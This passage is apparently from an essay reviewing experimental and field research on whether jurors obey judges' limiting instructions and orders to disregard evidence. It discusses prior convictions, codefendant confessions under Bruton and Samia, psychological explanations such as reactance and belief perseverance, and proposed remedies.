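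The limiting instruction made no detectable difference. But if the six groups were about equal in size, only about 35 people read about the conviction, and about half of those read the instruction. An experiment that small could detect only a very large benefit.

*This Is Your Sword* (Stanchi and Bowen, 2014) notes that jurors in the Colorado experiment also rated the convicted defendant as less credible. So a record can lower credibility, even though it did not in Boston. The Colorado jurors appear to have drawn both the permitted inference and the forbidden one.

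### A conviction offered to prove identity

Prosecutors can also use a past crime against a defendant who never testifies. Federal Rule of Evidence 404(b) forbids them to use it to show that he has a bad character and acted accordingly, but may allow it for another purpose, such as proving his motive, his intent or that he is the person who committed the crime charged.

Cicchini and White, in *Convictions Based on Character* (2018), tested the identity version on 249 Americans recruited online. In their invented case, a woman fell asleep on a couch at a party and woke to find a man touching her buttocks. She believed he was the defendant, whom she had met that evening. The defendant said he had only checked whether she was all right.

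About half of the participants read a stipulation, a formal agreement between the two sides that jurors must accept as proved. It established that the defendant was the man standing over the alleged victim and that no other man was in the room or came in later, so if anyone had assaulted her, it was him. For the rest, there was no stipulation, and a detective testified that the defendant had a conviction for touching another woman without her consent three years earlier. The judge told these participants to consider the conviction only on the issue of identity, and not to conclude that he was "a bad person and for that reason" guilty. Cicchini and White chose this instruction because it was the most favourable to defendants that they could find.

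Participants who read about the conviction voted guilty more often than those who read the stipulation (48.0% versus 33.1%), and they were more confident in their verdicts.

The design accounts for the fact that even a permitted use of the prior conviction can change the verdict. Jurors who used it only to decide who was in the room could at most become certain that it was the defendant, and the stipulation had already made the first group certain of that. Obedient jurors should therefore have convicted no more than about 33% of the time. The other 15 percentage points must have come from something else, most likely the belief that he had done it again.

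Another possible explanation is that a defendant who agrees to damaging facts seems honest, which lowered the first group's rate. The experiment also had no group that read about the conviction without an instruction. Cicchini and White conclude that such instructions "are not effective", but their results show only that a carefully worded instruction did not remove the whole effect, and it might have removed some.

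### A conviction in a civil trial

Most of these experiments concern a criminal defendant's prior conviction, but Stanchi and Bowen studied a plaintiff's conviction in a civil case. Their 247 participants had reported for jury duty in Philadelphia or in Everett, Washington, and been dismissed. They watched a 40-minute video of a trial in which a motorist claimed that a truck had swerved into his lane and forced him into a guardrail. In some versions, jurors learned that the motorist had been convicted seven years earlier of theft by deception for passing bad checks. The truck driver's lawyer argued that the conviction showed the motorist was a liar, and jurors received no limiting instruction.

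Jurors again failed to use a conviction for the permitted purpose, even when a lawyer urged them to. The share who believed the motorist was 47.4% without the conviction, 49.4% when his own lawyer revealed it and 46.3% when the other side did. He won slightly more often with a conviction than without one. Stanchi and Bowen suspect that some jurors sympathised with him or resented the attack.

The conviction did seem to change how jurors reached their decisions. Among jurors who didn't know about it, a juror's belief in the motorist was unrelated to their belief in the truck driver. They could believe both men, or neither, and decide the case on the rest of the evidence. Among jurors who knew, the two beliefs had a negative correlation of about −0.4, so those who believed one man tended to disbelieve the other. Stanchi and Bowen call this a "zero-sum" contest of credibility. Jurors who knew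 about the bad checks also didn't mention the weaknesses in the motorist's account. None of them named his impatient or reckless driving as a harmful fact, while a quarter of the other jurors did.

If this is right, a conviction can draw attention away from the accident and so do harm that does not show up in the verdict or the credibility rating. But Stanchi and Bowen had not predicted this pattern and found it only after comparing many pairs of answers. A weaker version also appeared among jurors who had not heard about the conviction, once the analysis adjusted for how important they thought the harmful facts were. The pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment.

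In an earlier civil experiment, by Sarah Tanford and Michele Cox in 1988, the defendant had a perjury conviction. Stanchi and Bowen report that the conviction made jurors trust him less only when the judge did not tell them to use it for judging credibility. When the judge gave that instruction, jurors were less likely to find him untrustworthy, even though the instruction was meant to let them use the conviction that way.

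### Criminal records and real verdicts

In real trials, a jury's knowledge of a criminal record seems to matter less. Laudan and Allen examined data that the National Center for State Courts had collected from 358 criminal trials in four American cities in 2000 and 2001. Juries convicted about 76% of defendants who had records and 56% of those who didn't. But among defendants with records, the conviction rate differed little between those whose juries learned of the record and those whose juries didn't.

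| Defendants with criminal records | Convicted when the jury did not know | Convicted when the jury knew |
|---|---|---|
| Did not testify | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Testified | 76.6% | 77.8% |

Laudan and Allen offer two explanations. The first is that jurors may guess that a defendant has a record. A defendant with a clean record can say so, call witnesses to his good character and testify freely, so jurors may suspect one who does none of this. The second is that police and prosecutors may build stronger cases against people with records. If the first explanation is right, hiding a record achieves little, and it may even hurt innocent people with clean records who stay silent.

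They also criticise the mock trials. Researchers write close cases, in which almost any extra evidence against the defendant will tip some jurors into voting guilty. Most real cases aren't close, they argue, so a large effect in an experiment is weak evidence about the average trial. Nor does it show that jurors give a defendant's record more weight than it deserves.

The objection about close cases is good, but the comparison of real verdicts is weaker than it looks. Jurors rarely learned of a silent defendant's record, and the reported rates imply that the 72.7% comes from only about a dozen trials. In a broader count of the same data, Daniel Givelber and Amy Farrell found a conviction rate of 78.8% for 177 defendants whose records the jury didn't know about and 81.4% for 72 whose records it did. With so few defendants, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 8 points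 fewer convictions to 13 points more when the jury knew of the record. That is good evidence against an average effect as large as the 20 points in Wissler and Saks' experiment, but a smaller effect is still possible.

The defendants were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. Judges can exclude the most inflammatory convictions, and defendants who most fear the effect of their records can choose not to testify. The records that juries heard about may therefore have been the less damaging ones.

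Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans studied the same trials in 2009. They found that knowing about the defendant's record significantly increased the chance of a conviction when jurors rated the evidence as neither very strong nor very weak, according to FindLaw's *The Costs of Testifying in One's Own Defense*. The experiments would predict an effect in such cases. The two analyses are compatible, since an effect confined to close cases can nearly disappear in an average over all cases.

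*Prior Convictions at Criminal Trials* (Dorf on Law, 2009) reports that the record did not change how these real jurors saw the defendant's credibility. Nor did they seem to count it as evidence of guilt. Jurors who convicted a defendant whose record they knew rated the prosecution's evidence as no stronger than did jurors who acquitted a defendant whose record they had not heard about. Perhaps knowing the record led jurors to convict on less proof. Wissler and Saks had also raised this possibility, reasoning that jurors worry less about wrongly convicting someone who already has a criminal record. That use of the record would also be forbidden, but it differs from inferring that the defendant offended again.

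Laudan and Allen set out to test common beliefs about criminal records, and the only one they accept is that juries generally ignore limiting instructions.

### Confessions that count against one defendant only

In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the limiting instruction separated defendants instead of questions.

George Bruton and William Evans stood trial together for armed postal robbery. Evans had told a postal inspector that he and Bruton committed the robbery. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but Evans didn't testify, so Bruton's lawyer couldn't cross-examine him. The judge told the jury not to use the confession against Bruton. The US Supreme Court held that this instruction was not enough to protect Bruton's right. It accepted that jurors can follow many instructions, but said that in some situations "the practical and human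 limitations of the jury system cannot be ignored".

Justice Benjamin Cardozo had used similar reasoning in 1933, when he rejected an argument that jurors could hear a murder victim's words, "Dr. Shepard has poisoned me", without taking them as proof that he had poisoned her. The treatise section *Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions* quotes his view that such a subtle distinction was "beyond the compass of ordinary minds". It also describes *Bruton* as one of the few cases in which the Court has rejected the maxim that juries follow instructions.

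Later decisions narrowed the exception:

- *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987) allowed a confession after prosecutors had removed every reference to Clarissa Marsh, the other defendant. It incriminated her only in combination with other evidence, including her own testimony. The Court reasoned that a confession naming the defendant is more vivid and harder to put out of mind, whereas an instruction may stop jurors from starting on a chain of inference.
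- *Gray v. Maryland* (1998) held that simply replacing a name with a blank or the word "deleted" can leave a confession as directly accusing as before.
- The Supreme Court's *Samia v. United States* (2023) allowed a confession that replaced the defendant's name with "other person".

Adam Samia, Carl Stillwell and Joseph Hunter stood trial together for the murder of a real estate broker in the Philippines. Stillwell had confessed to driving the van in which she died and had named Samia as the gunman. An agent told the jury that Stillwell had described a time when "the other person he was with" pulled the trigger. The judge told jurors that this testimony counted only against Stillwell. But the prosecutor had already said in the opening statement that Stillwell was driving and Samia was in the passenger seat with the gun, so jurors could easily work out that the other person was Samia.

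The Court upheld Samia's conviction by 6 votes to 3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Samia v. United States* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, relied on historical practice, earlier decisions and the presumption that jurors follow instructions. He pointed out that courts already trust jurors with more damaging material. If police question a suspect without giving the required warnings, for example, prosecutors may use his statements to challenge his credibility, as long as the judge tells jurors not to treat them as evidence of guilt. Thomas also warned that unnecessary exceptions to the presumption would threaten much of the law of evidence.

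That warning explains why courts need the presumption, but it isn't evidence that the presumption is true. The comparison with unwarned statements isn't evidence either, because it assumes that jurors obey the limiting instruction in those cases too. The experiments on criminal records give some reason to doubt that jurors obey such instructions, although they didn't test confessions by a codefendant.

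The dissenting justices thought that the majority's reasoning left *Bruton* with little support. *SCOTUS limits practical effect of Bruton's rule* (Wisconsin State Public Defender, 2023) quotes them as saying that the majority believes the rule "should go". The rule survives for now, but its effect depends largely on how prosecutors edit a confession. They can't rely on replacing the defendant's name with a blank, but they may be able to replace it with "other person", even if jurors can easily tell who that is.

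## Why instructions to jurors fail or backfire

In *Bruton*, the Supreme Court referred to the risk that a jury "will not, or cannot" follow instructions. Psychologists' explanations fall into the same two groups. Either jurors could set the evidence aside but choose to use it, or they try to set it aside and it affects them anyway.

If jurors are unwilling to ignore excluded evidence, the judge's reason for excluding it should matter a great deal, since a good reason can change what people want to do. The evidence should also mainly affect jurors who think it right to use it. If jurors are unable to ignore the evidence, a good reason should help much less, and the evidence should affect even those who sincerely want to ignore it. Some jurors may also misunderstand the instruction because of how it is worded.

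### The wish to reach the right verdict

The best-known evidence that jurors can be unwilling to follow instructions comes from Kassin and Sommers' experiment with 81 mock jurors. When the judge excluded the defendant's recorded phone call for lack of a warrant, 55% voted guilty, compared with only 24% when the judge excluded it because the recording was inaudible.

Jurors complied selectively, which a failure of memory can't explain. Both groups had just learned what the man said, and the judge told both to ignore it. If the call had swayed jurors against their will, it should have done so in both groups. But a juror who wants to convict the right person has no use for an inaudible recording, while a clear one is just as informative whether or not the police had a warrant.

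The jurors with the inaudible recording may not have been obeying the judge, since they might have discounted such poor evidence without any instruction. But the result shows that they could undo the recording's influence once they saw a reason to. The percentages fit small groups of 19 to 21 people, so the gap between the two reasons is probably 11 guilty votes out of 20 against 5 out of 21. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time.

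Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "biased"*, found the same pattern in a mock trial with 571 participants. They attributed the difference to how much jurors wanted to use the call. That alone doesn't settle whether jurors wanted to use the call before they judged the man guilty, because a juror who had already decided he was guilty might also say the call ought to count.

Another experiment by Dietvorst and Simonsohn avoids this problem. Participants had to predict how somebody else would answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers first asked participants whether they would use the correct answer if they knew it, and then randomly told the answer to some of them. People who know an answer usually overestimate how many others will get it right, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The researchers found this bias only in participants who had said they would use the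 answer.

Many people evidently see nothing wrong with using such information. Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019) describes a related experiment in which 73% of participants thought that knowing the answer would make their predictions about other people more accurate. Most participants probably weren't trying to ignore the answer, although earlier researchers had assumed that they were trying and failing. However, a quiz question is much simpler than a trial and gives people little chance to build other beliefs on what they have learned.

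An older experiment tested the two explanations against each other. Werner, Kagehiro and Strube (1982), in *Conviction proneness and the authoritarian juror*, gave 120 undergraduates a test of authoritarianism (roughly, deference to authority and readiness to punish people who defy it). The students then judged a case in which a wiretap either incriminated the defendant or cleared him, and the judge either admitted or excluded it. The results fitted a bias for or against the defendant. If authoritarian jurors were simply worse at ignoring information, excluded wiretaps of both kinds should have swayed them.

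### Reactance

People often want something more once somebody forbids it. In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm called this reactance and explained it as an attempt to restore a freedom that someone feels is under threat. In one of his experiments, people offered a choice of music liked one of the selections more after the researchers withdrew it. Jurors might likewise resent a judge who tells them what they may think about.

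Reactance is a form of unwillingness that doesn't depend on wanting an accurate verdict. It predicts that a firm instruction will work worse than a mild one, and that an instruction can give evidence more influence than if the judge had said nothing.

In 1977, Sharon Wolf and David Montgomery compared mild and strong admonitions to disregard testimony. According to *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* (Wilson, Spellman and York, 2014), jurors who received the strong admonition reported a greater desire to consider the testimony than jurors who did not, and the testimony influenced them. Their reported desire matters because a strong admonition might also backfire by drawing attention to the testimony, without making jurors want to use it.

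Other tests of reactance are less clear. In *Reactance and Conflict as Determinants of Judgement in a Mock Jury Experiment*, Lenehan and O'Neill (1981) had 180 students read part of the transcript of a real rape case. They varied whom the contested evidence damaged, whether the judge admitted it, and whether the judge's final charge to the jury was neutral or biased. They found reactance when both the evidence and the charge went against the defendant, and a similar effect when the bias was against the victim. But there were 18 versions of the trial, and only about ten students read each one. A biased charge also gives jurors much more to resent than an ordinary instruction does.

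Follert (1982), in *Reactance in the Jury Room*, tested whether jurors are less resistant to a ruling excluding evidence if the judge explains it. In a murder and robbery case, the excluded evidence had no significant effect on verdicts, and the explanation may have reduced reactance when jurors chose a sentence. In an assault case about money, the explanation made jurors rely more on the excluded evidence, so it is hard to draw a general lesson from the study.

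Reactance has better support outside the courtroom. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested it on 955 people in the context of advice and found that the theory's account of the process fitted better than the alternatives. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, participants who thought a restriction on their freedom was certain to take effect came to view it more favourably, while those who thought it less certain showed reactance and came to view it less favourably. By that logic, jurors should be prone to reactance, since judges cannot enforce instructions inside the jury room.

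### Trying not to think about it

Suppose a juror wants to obey and tries not to think about a confession. According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's ironic-process theory, the effort itself can keep the confession in mind:

1. The juror looks for something else to think about, which takes effort.
2. Meanwhile, a more automatic process checks whether thoughts of the confession have returned.
3. To recognise those thoughts, this check has to keep the confession close at hand.
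4. When something undermines the effort, such as fatigue or a complicated witness, the check continues and brings the confession to mind.

Wegner and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1987 by asking students not to think of a white bear. Wistrich and colleagues report that the students still thought of a white bear more than once a minute. Suppressing the thought also made them think of white bears more in a later session, when they no longer had to avoid doing so.

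In 1986 a federal appeals court said that telling jurors to draw one inference from evidence but not another is like telling someone not to think about a hippopotamus. The court wrote that each juror must have had both inferences somewhere in mind.

But having a thought in mind is different from basing a verdict on it. The students in the white bear study had no decision to make. A juror could think about a confession throughout deliberations and still vote to acquit because the remaining evidence is too weak. Ironic-process theory also doesn't easily explain the result for the inaudible recording in Kassin and Sommers' study. The judge told those jurors, too, to put the recording out of their minds, yet they voted like jurors who had never known about it.

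The theory may apply better to upsetting evidence. Wilson and colleagues cite research showing that people find emotionally charged information especially hard to suppress.

### Beliefs that outlast their source

People can keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false, which psychologists call belief perseverance. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, and later revealed that the scores were made up. The students who had been given high scores still expected to do better on a real version of the task than those who had been given low scores.

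The students had explained their scores to themselves, and they kept those explanations after the researchers withdrew the scores. One woman with a high score had decided that she was good at judging suicide notes because she enjoyed the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself. She still liked Plath without the score, so she still had a reason to think she was good at the task.

In Golding and Hauselt's experiment, 45% of the gossip's effect remained even when the stooge said the gossip was about somebody else. Unwillingness to disregard the gossip is unlikely to explain this, because students had no reason to hold another person's behaviour against the teaching assistant. Some students may have doubted the retraction, but otherwise this is good evidence that people can't always undo the effect of what they have heard.

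Belief perseverance should be stronger in people who have already formed an opinion. In *Pretrial publicity*, Freedman, Martin and Mota (1998) exposed 78 students to negative or neutral publicity about a defendant and showed them a videotaped trial at least a week later. The negative publicity significantly affected verdicts only among students asked for an opinion before the trial. This may also help explain why the inaudible recording had no detectable effect. Perhaps the ruling reached those jurors before they had drawn many conclusions from what they heard.

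### Evidence that changes how jurors read later evidence

Suppose jurors at a robbery trial hear that the defendant confessed. The next witness says that the defendant seemed nervous that evening and paid for dinner in cash. Without the confession, neither detail would mean much. With it, both seem to point to the robbery. If the judge then excludes the confession, jurors have two things to correct:

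case for guilt = confession + other evidence as jurors understood it after hearing the confession

The instruction mentions only the confession. The nervousness and the cash are still proper evidence, and jurors may not realise that they would have understood them differently without the confession. Wistrich and colleagues use the psychological term "mental contamination" for this and note that it can happen without people being aware of it.

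In a 1946 study, Solomon Asch read people six adjectives describing a person. Some heard "intelligent" first and "envious" last, and others heard the list in reverse. The first group mostly imagined an able person with some faults, while the second mostly imagined a person whose problems got in the way of his abilities. Qualities in the middle of the list, such as "impulsive", seemed good or bad depending on what came before them.

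Carlson and Russo found something similar in a mock trial, according to the press-release service Newswise. Before the trial, 126 students watched a 20-minute video for Wisconsin jurors that warned against forming hasty opinions. They then went through the evidence piece by piece, marking which side each piece favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards. 75% of them still distorted new evidence to favour the verdict they already leaned towards. A second experiment, with 148 prospective jurors from a county courthouse, also supported the researchers' prediction.

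Repeatedly asking people which side is ahead could itself make them take sides, as asking for an opinion seems to have done in the publicity experiment. Carlson and Russo also didn't study excluded evidence. Their result shows how a confession could distort the rest of a trial, but not how much of the failure of real instructions is due to that distortion.

Wilson and colleagues describe a related problem, in which jurors arrange the evidence into a story and find a fact that holds the story together harder to remove than an incidental one. For example, removing a confession that explains the nervousness, the cash and the missing money would leave a large gap in the story.

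### How strong is the evidence for backfire?

Wistrich and colleagues list other experiments besides Broeder's insurance experiment in which an instruction made things worse, including two by Sarah Tanford and Michele Cox on limiting instructions in civil trials. In one, the defendant had a perjury conviction, and jurors blamed the defendant more when the judge limited their use of the conviction than when the judge gave no instruction. The instruction also made them less likely to find the defendant untrustworthy. If both results are right, the instruction made jurors use the conviction less to judge credibility, which was permitted, and more to assign blame, which was forbidden.

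The lawyer's objection, rather than the judge's instruction, may cause some of these backfires. In a 1978 experiment by John Reinard and Rodney Reynolds, jurors used inadmissible testimony only when a lawyer had objected to it, whether or not the judge upheld the objection. Wilson and colleagues therefore compared objections with random interruptions. Objections made jurors use incriminating testimony more, while random interruptions made them use it less. If objections worked only by drawing attention to the testimony, random interruptions should have had the same effect. Wilson and colleagues conclude that jurors take an objection as a sign that a lawyer is worried about the testimony, so they treat it as important.

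This offers another explanation for Broeder's result. The juries told to disregard the driver's insurance had also heard an objection, while those free to consider it had heard neither an objection nor an instruction.

Joel Lieberman and Jamie Arndt reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded that most studies find jurors do not follow instructions to ignore evidence or limit its use. In their view, such instructions are at best "relatively ineffective" and at worst make jurors pay more attention to the evidence. They thought reactance might often be the reason. But their review does not combine the experiments' results statistically, so it gives no estimate of how often instructions backfire or how large the effect usually is.

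Lawyers cite the review to argue against relying on instructions. One example is Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which comes from a brief asking courts to edit recordings of police interrogations. The brief also quotes Sklansky as writing that evidentiary instructions "do not work", but in his article that line states the conventional view, which he goes on to dispute.

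Large experiments give backfire less support. Engel and colleagues tested four versions of an instruction to ignore a wiretapped admission, and all four significantly reduced guilty votes, even though participants also heard that the defence lawyer had protested. The same four approaches did not increase guilty votes when the excluded evidence was a criminal record. Kassin and Sommers found no backfire either. Several experiments after Broeder's also found backfire, and it probably does happen, especially when a judge is heavy-handed or a lawyer makes a fuss. But other experiments found that instructions had no effect or reduced the influence of the evidence. The evidence so far suggests that an instruction is more likely to have too little effect than to backfire.

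### Overcorrection

Jurors can also overcorrect, because a juror who can't tell how much a piece of evidence has influenced them has to guess how much to correct for it.

Schul and Goren (1997), in *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence*, found signs of this in three experiments. Participants read several testimonies, one of which gave either strong or weak evidence of guilt. They judged the defendant more likely to be guilty with strong testimony than with weak testimony when told to use it, but less likely when told to ignore it. Apparently they recognised strong testimony as a bigger threat to their judgment and corrected more for it. Reactance and ironic processes should both produce the reverse, since strong testimony should be more tempting to use and harder to forget.

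Comparing strong testimony with weak doesn't show whether either group ended up below people who heard no such testimony, but Engel and colleagues included a group that never heard about the defendant's criminal record. Hearing about the record hadn't increased guilty votes in their experiment. In one version, the judge warned participants that such information is difficult to disregard and asked them to try not to let it bias them. About 40% of these participants voted guilty, converting from the reported odds, compared with 56% of those who never heard about the record. The warned participants may have corrected for a bias they didn't have. However, this was one of several comparisons, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for that.

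Freedman and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment on pretrial publicity with 99 students. The publicity had no overall effect on opinions of guilt, but a specific admonition to ignore information from outside the trial made students less likely to think the defendant guilty. Cope (1988), in *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?*, also reported that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they slant their thinking in the defendant's favour. These jurors are willing to follow the judge but don't know how much to correct for the evidence.

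### Which explanation fits which evidence

When jurors fail to ignore believable evidence that the law excludes, such as a recording made without a warrant, unwillingness is a better explanation than inability. Jurors treated the same phone call very differently depending on the judge's reason for excluding it, and the replication with 571 people found this too. Some jurors may also have been unable to ignore the call, but inability alone can't explain the difference.

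But settlement demands influenced judges' awards even though the judges had no obvious reason to want to use them. Seeing one number seems to influence a person's choice of another, even when they would prefer that it didn't.

When people learn that evidence is false or worthless, most are willing to disregard it and can largely do so. Belief perseverance best explains the influence that remains, as with the gossip about the teaching assistant. This influence should be stronger when people have already built an explanation on the evidence.

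Some results fit both explanations. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported Jonathan Casper's study of lawsuits over illegal police searches. Jurors awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when they knew the search had uncovered wrongdoing, and more than 65% of the time when it had found nothing or they didn't know the outcome. The judge's order to ignore what the police had found didn't seem to help. Casper thought jurors were unable to obey. Knowing the outcome may well have made the search look more reasonable, but jurors may also have disliked giving money to a wrongdoer.

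Criminal records are the hardest case, because the permitted use requires jurors to think about the defendant's character. The legal scholar Dan Simon, quoted by Stetson University, argues that people make many social judgments automatically and can't turn information on and off at will. If so, a juror who asks whether a burglar would lie has probably already begun to wonder whether he would steal again. But more than half of the people in Wissler and Saks' experiment who knew about a record said it had made the defendant's guilt more likely. They were aware of at least some of its influence, and perhaps saw nothing wrong with it or misunderstood the instruction. Researchers could test this by asking jurors beforehand whether they would treat a record as evidence of guilt, as Dietvorst and Simonsohn did with the quiz answers, and then checking whether it affects the verdicts of those who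 say no.

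## What helps jurors keep to the permitted use

Courts can stop jurors from hearing forbidden evidence, or try to limit its influence after they have heard it. Psychologists have mostly studied the second approach, perhaps because a judge can easily add a few sentences of instruction. Nearly all of their experiments concern evidence that jurors must disregard altogether. Some of the remedies would work poorly with a limiting instruction, because a judge who persuades jurors that an old conviction is worthless also stops them from using it for the permitted purpose of judging the defendant's honesty.

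### Explaining the ruling and rewording the instruction

Mock jurors in Kassin and Sommers' experiment ignored a recording when they had a reason to think it worthless. In *Disentangling the Evidence*, mock jurors read a summary of a murder trial that included an incriminating letter. Some also read about an incriminating wiretap, which the judge either admitted or excluded as unreliable. Jurors disregarded the unreliable wiretap and could separate it from the letter even when the same witness had presented both.

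Judges can't honestly call most excluded evidence unreliable, though, and explaining the law is less dependable. Pickel (1995), in *Inducing Jurors to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, played students an audiotape of a theft trial in which the defence objected to some prosecution testimony. The testimony either mentioned an earlier conviction or was hearsay (a report of what somebody said outside court). In three groups, the judge admitted the testimony, excluded it, or excluded it and explained the legal basis. A fourth group never heard it. The explanation backfired for the conviction but not for the hearsay. Changing how credible the witness seemed made no difference.

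A third experiment suggested that students already had different views on whether it was fair to use each kind of evidence. Presumably many thought it fair to count a conviction against a defendant, and hearing the legal reason against doing so did not change their minds.

In Dietvorst and Simonsohn's mock trial, by contrast, jurors learned that the police had obtained evidence illegally, and according to Chicago Booth Review, those who received a fuller explanation ignored it more often. But Engel and colleagues found no such benefit when they randomly assigned 352 people to one of four instructions about a wiretapped admission. The percentages below are converted from their reported odds.

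| Instruction about the wiretap | Guilty votes | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard it | 82.3% | 0.69 |
| Disregard it, because recording it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 82.6% | 0.70 |
| Disregarding it is difficult, so make an effort not to let it bias you | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| Disregard it, and earn 50 cents if your verdict matches the majority of people who never heard it | 75.4% | 0.51 |

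The differences between the four instructions are small enough to be due to chance. No court could offer the payment, but it is still informative because about half of the wiretap's influence remained even when participants had a financial reason to decide as if they had never heard it. Either 50 cents was too little to change what they wanted, or they couldn't work out how they would have voted without the wiretap.

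McCowan (2022), in *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence*, tested instructions meant to help jurors notice where their reactions came from. The instructions drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by a few basic values, such as purity or respect for authority, which they rank differently. In one experiment, 544 people read the transcript of a sexual assault case, and the prejudicial evidence concerned sexual history. In the other, 509 people read an assault and battery case, and the evidence concerned membership of an organisation. Those who saw the evidence received the standard instruction, the new one or no instruction.

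Participants' moral values affected how strongly the evidence influenced them. In most cases this happened whichever instruction they received, so the new wording did not help. McCowan also surveyed 138 attorneys, more than three quarters of whom had encountered prejudicial evidence in their cases.

### Making jurors suspicious

In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (1997), Steven Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson reported two studies of a more successful approach. In one, participants read a newspaper article containing incriminating information about a defendant, in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing it. In the other, the defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and questioned why the prosecutor had introduced it. In both studies, jurors who encountered the lawyer's questioning convicted at about the same rate as jurors who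 had never come across the information.

In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, an objection on its own made jurors rely more on testimony, so the accusation about motives was presumably what made them rely on it less. Perhaps jurors who suspect a prosecutor of trying to manipulate them resist by ignoring the evidence.

Only a lawyer can use this remedy, because a judge has to appear impartial, and questioning one side's motives would give that side grounds for appeal. The remedy also isn't neutral, since jurors who distrust the prosecutor may discount proper evidence too. Their verdicts could then match those of unexposed jurors because this mistake offsets their misuse of the restricted evidence.

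### A package of four remedies

Pamela Sandberg, Tess Neal and Karey O'Hara, who wrote *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested suspicion together with three other remedies. Their invented defendant had shot a man in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. Jurors learned of an old conviction, and the judge told them to disregard it. The researchers then added or left out each of these:

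- **Suspicion:** in the closing argument, the defence lawyer asked why the prosecution had brought up an old conviction at all, and suggested that its case was weak.
- **Reason:** the judge explained that the conviction was too old and that the rules treat old convictions as less relevant.
- **Commitment:** at the start, jurors promised to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- **Advice:** jurors suggested ways to help future jurors disregard such evidence.

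The researchers divided 322 people among the 16 possible combinations of four remedies, each present or absent. Each combination had only about 20 people, but this factorial design uses the whole sample to estimate each remedy's effect. The effect of suspicion, for example, comes from comparing the half of the sample that received it with the half that didn't.

No remedy had a detectable effect on its own. Jurors who received the suspicion remedy voted not guilty 52% of the time, compared with 51% for commitment, 48% for advice and 44% for the judge's reason. The low figure for the judge's reason may be due to chance, but it fits Pickel's finding that legal explanations don't help with convictions. The researchers tested 15 effects and interactions, and only the interaction of all four remedies was statistically significant. They reported that not-guilty votes rose from 48% with no remedies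 to 60% with all four, and concluded that using all four worked best.

This conclusion is doubtful because of how the interaction works. The researchers used effect coding, which scores each remedy +1 if a juror received it and −1 if not. The interaction term multiplies the four scores:

interaction = suspicion × reason × commitment × advice

The product is +1 for jurors who received all four remedies, two or none, because pairs of minus signs cancel, and −1 for those who received one or three. The significant result therefore means that jurors acquitted more often after an even number of remedies than after an odd number, which no theory of jury behaviour predicts. Even if none of the remedies had any effect, 15 independent tests would produce at least one significant result more than half the time.

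The published coefficients also imply a not-guilty rate of about 55%, rather than 48%, for jurors who received no remedies, and about 65% for those who received everything except the judge's reason. These differences don't mean much because the groups are so small, but they give no reason to prefer the full package.

The second trial is easier to interpret. Sandberg and colleagues randomly assigned 624 new participants to four versions of the same case.

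| What jurors heard | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the conviction | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four remedies | 37.2% |

The conviction raised guilty votes by only about one percentage point, so there was almost no bias to remove. The four groups did not differ significantly overall. The package group convicted less often than the group that received only the instruction, but the *p*-value was 0.098. A one-tailed test, which excludes the possibility that the package made things worse, gives 0.049, just under the usual threshold. A peer reviewer of *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* objected to this test. The researchers had predicted the direction, which partly justifies the choice, but the result is weak either way. Participants also spent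 an average of only eight minutes on the study, which had no attention checks.

The guilty vote was about six points lower among jurors given the package than among jurors who had never heard about the conviction, although a gap that size could easily be chance. If the gap is real, the package must have done something other than remove the conviction's influence. The most likely cause is the defence lawyer's speech, because the lawyer told jurors that the prosecution's case was weak, and no other group heard that argument. To test this, researchers would need another group that hears a similar attack on the prosecution's case but nothing about a conviction.

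These trials also can't separate the effect of what jurors heard from the effect of when they heard it, because commitment and advice always came before the evidence, while the reason and the suspicion always came after it. The promise at the start had no detectable benefit on its own. The best support for any particular timing is still Steblay and colleagues' finding about reminders at the end of a trial.

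### Deliberation

Deliberation, which is already part of every jury trial, helped in Kerwin and Shaffer's experiment. It also helped in the two experiments in *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence* (London and Nunez, 2000). Inadmissible evidence biased the mock jurors before they deliberated, but less so afterwards. In the first experiment, the judge excluded incriminating evidence to protect the defendant's right to due process. Legal grounds like this often fail to persuade individual jurors, but the mock jurors disregarded the evidence after deliberating. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which used less incriminating evidence.

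Jurors in the second experiment also misjudged how much the evidence had affected their verdicts. If jurors don't notice their own bias, the correction probably comes from the other jurors. That would fit Kerwin and Shaffer's finding that deliberation changed verdicts but not private beliefs.

Mock juries that start out evenly divided tend to acquit, so some of the switches from guilty to not guilty during deliberation may have nothing to do with the evidence. To show that jurors have stopped using what they heard, a study needs a comparison group that also deliberates.

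Deliberation may also be less useful for limiting instructions than for instructions to disregard evidence. Nobody can properly mention an excluded recording, but a juror may mention a burglary conviction when the group discusses whether the defendant lied, which reminds everyone of the burglary without giving the others a clear moment to object. This could explain why Hans and Doob found that deliberation strengthened the influence of a criminal record, but no one seems to have tested this explanation directly.

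### Keeping the evidence from jurors

Lawyers who expect damaging evidence can ask the judge to exclude it before the trial starts, but if the judge agrees, jurors can't use it for the permitted purpose either.

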